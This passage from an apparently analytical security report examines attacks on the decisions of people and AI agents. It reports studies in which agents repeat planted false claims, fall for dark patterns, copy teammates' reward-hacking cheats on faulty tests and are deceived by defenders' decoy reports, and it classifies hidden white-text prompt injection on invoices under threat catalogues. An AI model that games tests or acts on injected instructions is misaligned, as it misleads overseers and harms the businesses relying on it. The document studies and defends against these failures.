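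Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, tested false claims more directly by placing them in the text given to seven models. One false claim was that SHA-256, a standard method for computing file hashes, had been proven reversible. Six of the seven models repeated more of the false claims when told to verify claims. For GPT-4.1-nano, the share it repeated rose from 56.7% to 78.7%.

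Aydin suggests that the instruction backfired because the models had no way to verify anything. Another possible reason is that a model asked to check a claim has to mention it, and a count of repeated claims might include those it mentioned only to reject. The experiment also measured what the models wrote rather than what they decided.

False facts may last longer if an agent saves them. In their survey of agent security, Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could use an agent's long-term memory to poison its later decisions. For example, an invoice agent might read on a supplier's website that the supplier always delivers before billing, and save this in its notes. A month later, the note could look like the company's own knowledge unless the agent recorded where it came from.

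### People and agents on the same web pages

Two studies measured how people and agents respond to dark patterns, which are web page designs that manipulate users into choices they didn't intend. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 tasks, each with one dark pattern, and tested six agents and 200 people. The dark patterns succeeded against people 31% of the time and against agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks.

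| Design | Example | Success against people | Success against agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item already in the basket | 55% | 50–86% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 23% | 50–88% |
| Misdirection | A confusingly worded question | 23% | 47–66% |
| Social proof | Claims that many people are buying | 18% | 60–94% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is hard to cancel | 44% | 86–100% |
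| Forced action | Unnecessary account creation | 34% | 46–72% |

The gap was widest for social proof, and smallest for sneaking, where the best agent did slightly better than people.

Some of these pages also contained orders. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash saw a pop-up with an order to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With little time to reason, the agent dismissed this as marketing and bought another model. With much more reasoning, it also ignored the order and closed the pop-up, but later took the advertisement as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

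Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. Among the Qwen 2.5-VL models, the designs succeeded 38.5% of the time against the smallest version and 73.7% against the largest. But the smallest version completed only 11.7% of the tasks, so in about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the design. Larger models may have seemed more vulnerable partly because they got far enough in the tasks to fall for the designs.

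Newer models, however, seem more resistant. In one of the *CAVEAT* marketplaces with the sales techniques turned on, GPT-5 never bought the best product at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 51.7% of the time. At high effort, Sol bought it 90% of the time. But Sol failed in all 50 runs with the larger catalogue, which suggests that this resistance depends on how much searching the task requires.

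Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied why people and agents fall for dark patterns. Both had trouble with pre-ticked boxes, trick questions and hidden information. People skimmed the page or accepted unfavourable terms out of habit. Agents prioritised finishing the task, and sometimes went ahead even after noting the problem in their written reasoning. When an unwanted extra item appeared in the basket, 70% of people noticed and removed it, but agents in similar situations left it there.

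The researchers also asked people to supervise an agent. Compared with people working alone, supervised agents avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often, four equally often and two less often. The groups were small, with roughly ten people for each design. Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page.

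### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments involving 20,111 agents, each one session of a model. Preregistered means that the plans and predictions were recorded in advance.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code just to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When they worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

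The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the example, because agents in teams also read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example. In a later experiment that isolated the example better, 44% of agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat, compared with 96% when it contained one.

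Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The cheats may have shown these agents how to pass the test as well as whether cheating was acceptable. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, but only if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw an accepted cheat.

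The influence was much weaker when it passed only through written notes. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with no examples to copy. Of the agents whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the rest. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

These experiments show that agents can be influenced by one another's example, but none tested an attack by an outsider. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the file belonged to the team. To exploit this weakness, an outsider would need to get an example into a record that other agents read. At a company with several invoice agents, one false invoice paid without a delivery note might be enough if the other agents could see the payment. The payment record would be accurate, but the agents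 might wrongly conclude that delivery notes were optional. Vaid tested only programming tasks, so it is unknown whether agents would copy a payment decision.

### Defenders who deceive attacking agents

Companies can use the same weakness against intruders. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) describes how the company tested traps, which it calls "context bombs", on AI agents using seven different models. Tracebit, which sells decoys to security teams, gave the agents limited access to a cloud computing system and two hours to break further into it. Nine kinds of trap, including false documents and slow or useless services, cut the average number of objectives reached per run from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 99% to 19%.

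An earlier version, which Tracebit tested in July, used text designed to trigger a model's safety rules and make it refuse to continue. The October traps relied more on false evidence. One was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Against four of the models, this report alone cut the runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and left real weaknesses untouched. Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine traps.

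The fake report meets all four conditions for a decision attack, although few people would call the company the attacker. The company may put any documents it likes on its own system, and it breaks no access control. The intruder's agent makes a worse choice because it misinterprets the report, as the company intended. The intruder suffers a decision loss because the best available choice was to attack the real targets.

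A fifth condition could solve this by requiring that the victim be entitled to make the decision. This would cover a company deciding which invoices to pay but exclude an intruder deciding which files to steal. However, the parties sometimes disagree about who is entitled. Suppose a shop forbids competitors' agents to collect its prices and shows them false ones. The shop may think the competitors have no right to the prices, while the competitors argue that anyone may read a public website.

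Leaving entitlement out of the definition and dealing with it in the threat model is simpler, because the threat model must already state what is protected and what counts as a loss. The fake report is then a defence in the company's threat model and an attack in the intruder's. The company still has to consider who else might read the report. If it hires a security tester whose AI agent believes the report, the agent may skip the real targets and miss weaknesses that an intruder could find.

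## How threat catalogues and new proposals classify these attacks

A security team writing a threat model can start from a threat catalogue, a published list of attacks or attackers' methods that gives them standard names. In some catalogues a wrong decision can count as a loss in itself, but in most it is only a step towards another loss, such as lost money. Researchers have also proposed new properties that security should protect, mostly under the name of cognitive security.

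The supplier that never delivered the forty office chairs is a useful test case. It claims in white text on its invoice that a manager has waived the delivery check, and the company's AI agent pays $12,000.

### STRIDE and NIST's taxonomy

Two Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999, and software developers still use it widely. The letters stand for six threats, each of which breaks one security property: spoofing (authentication), tampering (integrity), repudiation (non-repudiation), information disclosure (confidentiality), denial of service (availability) and elevation of privilege (authorisation).

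In STRIDE, the white text is closest to elevation of privilege, because a supplier has used a power that belongs to managers. An analyst could also call it spoofing, since the supplier presents the text as the company's own decision. STRIDE has no category for a wrong approval, so the analyst can only note it as a consequence of one of its six threats.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), comes closer. The 2025 edition sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal: disrupting a system, violating its integrity, extracting private information or, for generative models, bypassing limits on use. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. The false approval fits that description even if no money leaves the company.

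The taxonomy covers only AI systems, so it excludes a clerk who makes the same mistake. It also doesn't distinguish mistakes by size, so approving a false invoice for $12 is the same violation as approving one for $12,000.

### MITRE's catalogues

The US research organisation MITRE maintains several catalogues of attackers' behaviour. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which covers attacks on AI systems, groups methods under 16 tactics, or short-term goals. Under the Impact tactic, MITRE notes that business processes "can look fine" after an attacker has altered them. The invoice desk fits this description on the day after the payment, when every log looks normal.

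An analyst using MITRE ATLAS would classify the white text as indirect prompt injection and the missing $12,000 as *Financial Harm*, which covers losses through theft, fraud or forgery. ATLAS has no separate entry for the approval that connects them. *Financial Harm*'s parent category, *External Harms*, also fits awkwardly because it describes attackers who abuse their access to the victim's system, and the supplier had no access beyond permission to send invoices.

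ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for computer systems in general, reached version 20 in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Its entry for business email compromise, MITRE's *Financial Theft*, describes thieves as gaining "at the expense of the availability" of the victim's money. This brings fraud under the CIA triad only by extending availability from information to money, and by that reasoning any theft of property would be a loss of availability.

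Recording the loss does not necessarily help a team choose a defence. MITRE's D3FEND catalogue links attacks to defences through the digital objects that both involve, such as files or login sessions. It has no such objects yet for External Harms, Financial Harm or Financial Theft, so it cannot link them to any defence.

MITRE's newest catalogue is more useful for payments. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes seven tactics used in fraud against banks and their customers. The last is monetization, in which the fraudster turns the proceeds into usable funds. After mapping an incident to these tactics, a fraud team might temporarily lower transaction limits or require extra verification for larger transfers. But F3 covers only incidents that include some cyber-based technique, so a false invoice sent to a clerk by post could fall outside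 it, although it would cost the company just as much.

### OWASP's lists and DISARM

OWASP (2026), a non-profit software security foundation, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest, with sensitive information disclosure second and misinformation seventh.

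The list mixes losses, such as disclosure of sensitive information, with causes, such as prompt injection. It treats wrong decisions only as intermediate steps towards other losses. In the 2026 edition, misinformation matters because it can lead to such losses by influencing a person's decision, a workflow or an agent's action.

OWASP has a separate list for AI agents, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces. Its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, is the natural category for the white text. If the agent only recommended the payment and a manager approved it, the attack would also fit Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as taking advantage of people's excessive trust in agents. *OWASP ASI09*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives "invoice copilot fraud" as an example of this category.

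DISARM catalogues the methods of influence operations. The attacker objectives it lists include making money and motivating people to act, so an analyst can record the decision an attacker wants, but as the attacker's aim, not as the victim's loss. The bank account that receives the money would fit DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0148*, which covers financial instruments that support fraud. DISARM is much better suited to the fake residents who campaigned against Lynas than to a single invoice sent to one AI agent.

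| Catalogue | The white text | The missing $12,000 | Is the wrong approval a loss in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege or spoofing | No entry | No, only a consequence |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | No separate entry | Yes, if an AI system made it |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection | Financial Harm | No, a step towards it |
| MITRE F3 | Execution, as a way to start a fraudulent payment | Monetization | No, a step towards it |
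| OWASP, language models | Prompt injection | No entry | No, a step towards other losses |
| OWASP, agents | Agent Goal Hijack | No entry | Partly, because the agent now serves the attacker's goal |
| DISARM | Poor fit | Making money, as the attacker's objective | No, only the attacker's aim |

The classification changes if the supplier leaves out the white text and sends a false delivery note under its own name. Nobody has injected an instruction or hijacked the agent's goal, so the best-fitting entry in each OWASP list no longer applies. No STRIDE category fits well either, because the supplier has not impersonated anyone or altered anything. ATLAS still covers the financial loss. NIST's definition of an integrity violation still fits the result, but prompt injection no longer explains how the attacker achieved it.

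### What the new proposals protect

Huang and Zhu apply the CIA triad to a person's perception, attention, memory and reasoning. Confidentiality fails when an attacker gets secrets out of someone, as in phishing. Integrity fails when an attacker manipulates the person's thinking into biased actions. Availability fails when the person has no attention or memory to spare, as in informational denial of service.

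The false delivery note is hard to classify under this definition of integrity. A clerk who pays because of it has read the note correctly, remembered the company's rule and applied it. The attacker corrupted the evidence but not the clerk's reasoning, so integrity has failed only if supplying false evidence counts as manipulating the clerk's thinking.

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) reinterprets the CIA triad for AI systems and adds two properties, trust and autonomy. Trust means justified confidence in what an AI system claims, even when someone is trying to manipulate the system. Autonomy means that people who use AI keep their independent judgement. Autonomy would cover a finance manager who signs whatever an agent recommends, but not an agent that pays invoices by itself, because no human judgement is involved. Trust overlaps heavily with Aydin's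 version of integrity, which already requires accurate reasoning despite hostile input.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) separates belief integrity more clearly from goal integrity. Belief integrity means keeping an agent's picture of the world accurate, which a false delivery note would undermine. Hidden instructions to approve an invoice attack goal integrity, which means keeping the agent's objectives in line with what the user wants.

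The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *CATv.2.0*, still a draft, sorts attacks on people, AI systems and organisations into four layers:

- **Structure** is the physical machinery of thought or computation. In 2019, attackers sent flashing images to the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter account to trigger seizures. The equivalent for an AI system is to lower a chip's voltage until it miscalculates.
- **Cognitive** attacks exploit internal processing. People are worse at spotting threats that rarely appear, so an attacker may succeed by attacking less often.
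- **Network** attacks exploit trust and social pressure. This layer includes fraudsters who pose as chief executives, and would include the supplier's claim about a manager's waiver.
- **Policy** attacks exploit formal rules, for instance by burying an organisation in data-protection requests. A false delivery note also fits here, because it satisfies the company's rule without the delivery that the rule was meant to ensure.

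Attacks on structure are not decision attacks, because a chip's miscalculation is not a misinterpretation. The draft also redefines "cognitive hacking". Cybenko and colleagues used the term for any attack that depends on users changing their behaviour. The draft uses it for exploiting how a system thinks, and classifies persuading someone that a lie is true as social engineering.

Definitions of cognitive security vary just as much. Allred and colleagues define it as the degree to which people rely on true and constructive information, rather than other information, to reach judgements and decisions that agree with the truth. The word "constructive" excludes true statements meant to mislead, such as the supplier's accounts that omit its lost customer. They contrast this with Ask and colleagues' recent definition, which requires trusted boundaries that shield the mind from any "unauthorized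 influence or access". This definition raises the problem of authorisation again, because the company permits its supplier to influence the clerk by sending invoices.

In the military literature, *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) defines its subject as a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making. It builds on US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which closely matches the four steps of a decision at the invoice desk. It also distinguishes acute effects, which appear within minutes or days, from chronic effects, which build up over weeks or years. For example, a fake report of a road accident might delay a convoy that day, and months of false reports might leave its commander unsure whom to believe.

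*Quantifying the Engagement Effectiveness of Cyber Cognitive Attacks* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which covers only malicious online communication aimed at the victim's subconscious. This excludes paper letters, and arguably any fraudulent invoice that a clerk reads carefully and believes.

### Detecting a failure and choosing a control

A security property is useful in practice if someone can tell when it has failed and respond. For these proposals, someone also has to say what the right decision would have been.

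| Proposal | Can anyone detect a violation? | Who judges the right decision? | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhu | Overload, with sensors; manipulation, only through its effects | Whoever defines the person's task | Displays that adapt to the user's attention |
| Aydin | Missing sources, yes; misplaced confidence, only with an outside check | Whoever chooses the benchmarks and reference sources | Testing each defence on the model that will use it |
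| *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* | Partly, through supervision and testing | The user for goals, the facts for beliefs | None; it recommends existing methods |
| Cognitive Attack Taxonomy | Not applicable: it classifies methods | Nobody | None |
| Allred and colleagues | Yes, in tests with known answers | The tester, by reference to the facts | None directly |
| Rushing and colleagues | Delays and reversals, yes; confident mistakes, often not | Commanders, through the aims of the mission | Rehearsals under false information |

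Rushing and colleagues illustrate their indicators with an invented country, Norland, where a military task force has 72 hours to respond to an ambiguous incident. Its commanders must decide whether to stop convoys, impose curfews and publicly blame someone. Analysts watch how long the staff take to confirm facts, how often they reverse decisions, and whether they depart from thresholds agreed beforehand. The attackers win, but the scenario only illustrates the method and contains no measurements.

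Slow decisions are weak evidence of an attack, since ordinary uncertainty also causes delay and a successful deception may cause none. The company's agent took its usual time to approve the false invoice and never reversed the decision. A check against agreed thresholds would catch a payment made without a delivery note, but not one made with a false note.

Tests with known answers avoid this problem. Allred and colleagues propose measuring what people judge to be true, what they do, and what they pass on to others. A company could plant 20 false invoices among genuine ones and record all three. A clerk might recognise 18 of them as false but still pay five of those because the supplier threatened to stop deliveries. This clerk might benefit from a rule that lets clerks delay suspicious payments without blame, but more training in spotting forgeries would not help much. The test measures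 how vulnerable the clerks are, but it does not identify false invoices outside the test.

Warehouse staff can check whether forty chairs arrived, but it is harder to judge whether the company should have paid a $50,000 deposit to a struggling supplier, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. None of the proposals solves this problem, which gets worse the more a decision depends on prediction or values.

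Many of the recommended controls are also familiar. Aydin recommends protecting trust by recording where each claim came from, stating uncertainty accurately and checking claims through a separate channel, and protecting autonomy by making users pause and confirm. A careful finance department already asks where a change in bank details came from and has a second person confirm it. Aydin also cites his study of 151 people, in which a three-minute lesson on thinking first and verifying improved security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points. This result supports training, which a company could provide without adopting new properties.

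### Aydin's risk score

Aydin goes further than the other proposals by giving each weakness a number. He ran 12,180 trials on seven AI models, covering seven kinds of weakness. For each one, he first calculates

R = E × I × κ

where E is the median share of attacks that succeeded, I is the impact, and κ reflects how much the models differed. He then rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 10:

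inherent risk = 10 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest values among the seven weaknesses. Finally, he measures how well a mitigation works:

η = 1 − (success rate with the mitigation / success rate without it)

An η of 1 means the mitigation stopped every attack, and a negative η means it made attacks more successful. Residual risk is inherent risk multiplied by 1 − η.

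| Weakness | Attacks that succeeded | Inherent risk | Median η | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing references | 93.1% | 9.33 | 0.00 | 9.34 |
| Drifting after repeated biased input | 86.7% | 8.91 | 0.08 | 8.23 |
| Failing to reconcile conflicting goals | 66.7% | 5.65 | 0.00 | 5.65 |
| Adopting a false role (identity confusion) | 21.7% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepting planted errors (source interference) | 55.9% | 5.21 | −0.32 | 6.87 |
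| Losing important points in excess material | 93.3% | 10.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Giving way to emotional framing (attention hijacking) | 94.4% | 9.64 | 0.02 | 9.41 |

Identity confusion has an inherent risk of 0 even though more than one in five attacks succeeded. This is because the rescaling always gives 0 to the weakness with the lowest R, however dangerous it is. Residual risk is calculated by multiplying inherent risk, so it is also 0 whatever the mitigation does.

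A threat's score also depends on which other threats are on the list, so it can change even if the models don't. If Aydin had left out identity confusion, source interference would have had the lowest R, and its inherent risk would have fallen from 5.21 to 0. The score for conflicting goals would have fallen from 5.65 to about 0.9.

The scores also cannot measure progress. If a new generation of models made every kind of attack a hundred times less likely to succeed, and the models differed from one another as much as before, all seven inherent scores would stay the same. Yet Aydin uses the residual scores to suggest whether a system is fit for use, with standard deployment below 5 and further controls required above 9. He calls these thresholds illustrative and advises adjusting them for each field, but adjusting them cannot make a relative score measure absolute risk. It would be better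 to multiply R by 10 without subtracting the minimum, which would give identity confusion a score of about 2.3.

The impact, I, is 1 for every weakness, so the score doesn't reflect how much a successful attack costs. Suppose identity confusion lets a supplier pose as a manager and obtain a false payment of $12,000, while emotional framing makes the agent query a genuine invoice at a cost of $50. At Aydin's success rates, the expected decision loss per attempt is about $2,600 for identity confusion, which scores 0, and $47 for emotional framing, which scores 9.64.

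The success rates are also hard to compare with each other. Aydin measures invented references by counting invalid identifiers for academic papers, and source interference by counting planted errors that the model adopts. A company that uses an agent to check invoices may care a great deal about adopted errors and very little about invalid paper identifiers.

His results for mitigations are more useful, though the headline figures are extremes. The best result was a 96% reduction in attack success, for one model's response to emotional framing, but the median reduction for emotional framing was only 2%. The worst was a 135% increase for one model with instructions to verify information, which were meant to stop source interference. Attacks on the second model succeeded 2.35 times as often with the mitigation, and since no success rate can exceed 100%, they must have succeeded less than 43%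 of the time without it.

A company that discovered this would remove the mitigation. Its remaining risk from source interference would then be the original 5.21 rather than the formula's 6.87.

Some of the samples may also be small. The least-tested weakness had 630 trials. If these were divided evenly among seven models and three conditions (normal use, attack, and attack with a mitigation), each model had 30 trials per condition. A success rate measured in 30 trials can easily be wrong by 15 percentage points or more. This matters more for the decimal places in the scores than for the large differences between models.

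Aydin recommends a special review before launch if any mitigation makes attacks succeed over 20% more often. The problems with the score don't affect this rule, because it compares the same model with and without a given defence. A company could apply it to false invoices by counting how many its agent approves before and after each change to the agent's instructions.

### Authority over opinion

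A security team responsible for protecting correct beliefs might claim authority over what people are allowed to think. If an employee doubts the company's official account of an accident, the team could treat the doubt as a sign of manipulation and try to correct it, even though the employee might be right.

Some of the military indicators make this mistake more likely. Rushing and colleagues count greater reliance on "non-authoritative sources" as evidence of disruption, and they list preserving trust in institutions among the defender's long-term aims. But official sources can be wrong or dishonest, and relying on other sources may then improve the decision. In the campaign against Lynas, a measure of trust in official statements would not have distinguished a resident with well-founded worries about waste from one misled by fake accounts.

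Rushing and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They want trust to be "calibrated", meaning that it matches the source's reliability, and they do not require everyone to agree. They also hold that winning a cognitive contest does not require control over belief. These limits are important, but someone still has to decide which sources are authoritative, and in their scenario a party to the conflict does so.

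Allred and colleagues offer better protection against abuse. They exclude beliefs, attitudes and political alignment from their measures of cognitive security, and count judgements, actions and information sharing only where these can be compared with true information. They treat truth as an objective reference point, but accept that the practical standard may vary with the organisation. That variation leaves some room for abuse, because a company convinced that its factory is safe could treat its own safety report as the truth and give a lower score to every employee who questions it.

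Measurement can be intrusive even if the standard is fair. Huang and Zhu propose tracking an operator's mental state in real time by combining data on motion, sound and the body's electrical signals. That may be reasonable in a nuclear plant's control room, where a missed alarm could kill people, but an invoice clerk has good reason to object, particularly if managers could use the same data to judge loyalty or effort.

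A security goal affects what a team measures, and a team judged on whether employees believe the right things has a reason to monitor what they read. Defenders of these properties can reply that a goal does not by itself give anyone new powers, and that companies already block fraudulent emails without controlling their employees' politics, but the incentive remains. Aydin's autonomy property works against that incentive because it treats the user's independent judgement as something to protect, including from the company's own AI.

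The danger is smallest when the threat model names a particular decision and the evidence that should settle it. For example, a company is entitled to decide when money leaves its account. It can leave the clerk free to believe the supplier while requiring the warehouse to confirm a delivery before anyone pays, and then check whether the warehouse did so.

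## Defences that limit what untrusted information can decide

If a company pays for chairs only after its warehouse has counted them, a supplier who lies about the delivery gains nothing, even if a clerk believes the lie. Few defences are this strong. Some only establish who sent a message, some force an attacker to deceive several people, and some limit the loss when a deception succeeds. Training and filters don't guarantee anything, but they can make mistakes less likely.

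### Proving who sent a message

A digital signature ties a document to its sender. The supplier computes it from the invoice with a secret key, and the customer checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the invoice on the way. A certificate from an organisation that both sides trust links the public key to the supplier's name. Cybenko and colleagues included this technology among their countermeasures because it exposes a server that impersonates another. A provenance record extends the same idea by listing where a piece of information came from and everyone who has handled it.

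At the invoice desk, digital signatures would stop an outsider who emails new bank details in a supplier's name, unless the outsider has stolen the supplier's key. A supplier could still bill for chairs it never delivered, because it can sign its own false delivery note. The signature would help only afterwards, because the supplier couldn't deny having sent the note.

Knowing a source's identity also doesn't tell the company how reliable the source is. Cybenko and colleagues suggested scoring each source's accuracy over repeated trials and across different users, and expected this to require time and wide agreement. A patient attacker can still earn a good score before attacking. For example, a supplier could deliver fifty small orders on time and then send a false invoice for a large one. Jia Tan built trust in a similar way before adding the XZ Utils backdoor. If the scores come from users'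 ratings, as they do in online shops, the software adds up opinions without evaluating the information, so an attacker with many accounts can raise the score directly.

### Comparing a claim with the past

When a company has only one source, it can check whether the source's latest claim fits the earlier ones. The Dartmouth researchers called this trajectory modelling. They gave the example of a weather sensor, whose readings a computer can compare with a forecast or with records from previous years. A large deviation is a reason to hesitate before acting.

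An attacker can defeat this check by changing the information gradually. Cybenko and colleagues compared the method to a well-written mystery novel, in which each twist is believable but the reader ends up far from the truth. If a supplier raises the price of a $300 chair by 2% a month, no invoice looks unusual beside the last one, but after a year the chair costs $380. To catch this, the company would have to compare each price with the original contract as well as the previous invoice.

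The check can also come too late. Thompson and Guillory argue that trajectory modelling would have flagged the sudden rise in NEI Webworld's share price. That could have warned people about to buy at $8 or $15, but the price rose because others had already believed the messages.

Another of the Dartmouth ideas came from a puzzle by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Someone thinks of a number between one and a million, and a second person can find it with twenty yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. Ulam asked how many questions the second person would need if the first could lie once or twice. If there are at most *k* lies, asking every question 2*k* + 1 times and taking the majority answer always works, but this takes sixty questions even if only one lie is possible. Mathematicians have looked for better methods in the theory of error-correcting codes, which let a computer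 recover a message that arrives with mistakes.

The puzzle assumes a series of questions and a known limit on the number of lies. Cybenko and colleagues doubted that the puzzle would help against the frauds they had documented, although it might help in a negotiation. A dishonest supplier can lie any number of times, and if every answer may be false, no number of questions can establish the truth.

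### The value of a second source

A second source can reveal a lie from the first only if it does not depend on the first. Suppose a clerk thinks an invoice has a 20% chance of being genuine and, as in the earlier example, should pay only if that chance is above 80%. A source confirms a genuine delivery 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time. One confirmation multiplies the odds that the invoice is genuine by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises the probability to 69%, still too low to pay. A second, independent confirmation multiplies the odds by 9 again and raises the probability to 95%.

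Now suppose the second source simply repeats the first with probability *c*, and otherwise checks for itself. Its confirmation then multiplies the odds by

(*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*))

| Chance that the second source copies the first | Second confirmation multiplies the odds by | Probability that the invoice is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 91.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 79.5% |
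| 0.9 | 1.1 | 71.0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 69.2% |

A one-in-ten chance that the second confirmation is a copy removes almost half its value. If the chance is one in two, the clerk should still refuse to pay. Counting many copies as separate sources causes a much larger error. A reader who treated five of the messages about NEI Webworld as independent sources of this quality would multiply the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049. If one person wrote all five, the correct figure is at most 9.

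The Dartmouth group began building software to help readers find a second source. It would collect articles similar to a suspicious news story, rank them with several search engines, and learn from the reader's feedback which rankings were useful. In the Emulex hoax, however, many of the similar articles would have been copies of Jakob's press release.

### Finding sources that work together

Cybenko and colleagues also wanted software to detect collusion. On a message board about shares, it would rate each post from "strong buy" to "strong sell" and flag posts far from the average. It would also look for posts that agree too closely, as a detective becomes suspicious when too many witnesses give exactly the same height and weight for a suspect. Statisticians had many tests for unusual individual values but far fewer for unlikely clusters, and the researchers knew of nobody building such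 a tool.

A program can also compare the writing style of texts and group those that probably have the same author. This method might have linked the hundreds of NEI messages to three men. It needs fairly long texts, and it is probably weaker now that a fraudster can ask a language model to write each message in a different style.

The group's most mathematical suggestion was the Byzantine generals problem. Several generals are plotting a coup, but some secretly support the ruler and may send different messages to different people. The task is to find rules for exchanging messages that bring all the reliable generals to the same conclusion. If the general who starts the exchange is reliable, that conclusion must also match what this general intended. If the starting general lies, the rules guarantee only agreement, so the reliable generals may all act on the same falsehood.

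The researchers thought the model, like Ulam's puzzle, needed a more orderly exchange of messages than their examples contained. A team of AI agents could exchange messages that way today. But if a supplier gave all of them the same forged delivery note, they could all agree to pay for chairs that never arrived.

### Call-backs, second approvals, delays and limits

Companies can also change the steps that lead to a payment rather than what employees believe. In a call-back check, an employee who is emailed new bank details for a supplier phones the supplier before using them. The employee must call a number the company already has, because a number in the email may belong to a fraudster.

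In the Oregon fraud described earlier, a bank's request for confirmation saved the city's money. In the Arup fraud, the employee checked with head office only after sending the money, and checking before the first transfer could have prevented the whole loss. These cases don't show how often call-backs succeed. The FBI's loss figures don't either, because they come from victims' complaints and mostly leave out payments that a phone call prevented.

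A call-back is worth its cost only where fraud is common enough. Suppose a call costs $10 of staff time and catches 90% of frauds, each of which would cost $12,000. If one in 100 requests to change bank details is fraudulent, each call prevents $108 in losses on average. If one in 10,000 ordinary invoices is fraudulent, each call prevents only $1.08, so phoning about every invoice would waste money.

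Requiring two people to approve a payment is the most familiar form of separation of duty. If each person misses 20% of false invoices and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If both read the same forged delivery note, the second might miss 90% of the invoices that fooled the first, and 18% would get through. The company gains much more by having each person check a different fact, so that nobody has to judge whether the supplier is honest. If the invoice is for chairs, a buyer can confirm that someone ordered them, the warehouse can count them, and a payments clerk can compare the account number with the one on file for the supplier.

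A delay gives someone time to notice a mistake, and cancelling a payment is much easier than recovering one. In 2025 the FBI froze only 59% of the money it pursued. But a delay helps only if someone checks the payment in the meantime. Arup took a week to discover its fraud, so a three-day hold might only have postponed the transfers.

Limits reduce the damage even when nobody suspects anything. A limit on each payment is easy to avoid. Arup's employee sent about HK$200 million in 15 transfers, and under a limit of HK$10 million the fraudsters could have asked for 20. A daily limit on the total sent to new accounts is stronger, because it gives

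maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone discovers the fraud

If a company limits payments to new accounts to $50,000 a day and discovers a fraud within a week, it can lose at most $350,000 through those payments. This holds only if the limit applies to all new accounts together and the person who receives the payment requests cannot raise it.

### What training changes

Many organisations rely on teaching staff to recognise deception. In one of the largest trials of such training, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. The organisation divided them at random into five groups. In four, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that email, and either plain text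 or an interactive exercise. In the control group, the link led to an error page.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. How recently employees had completed the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference to how often they clicked. The content of the email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

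More than half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who saw a page completed it. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues warn that these people may have been more careful to begin with.

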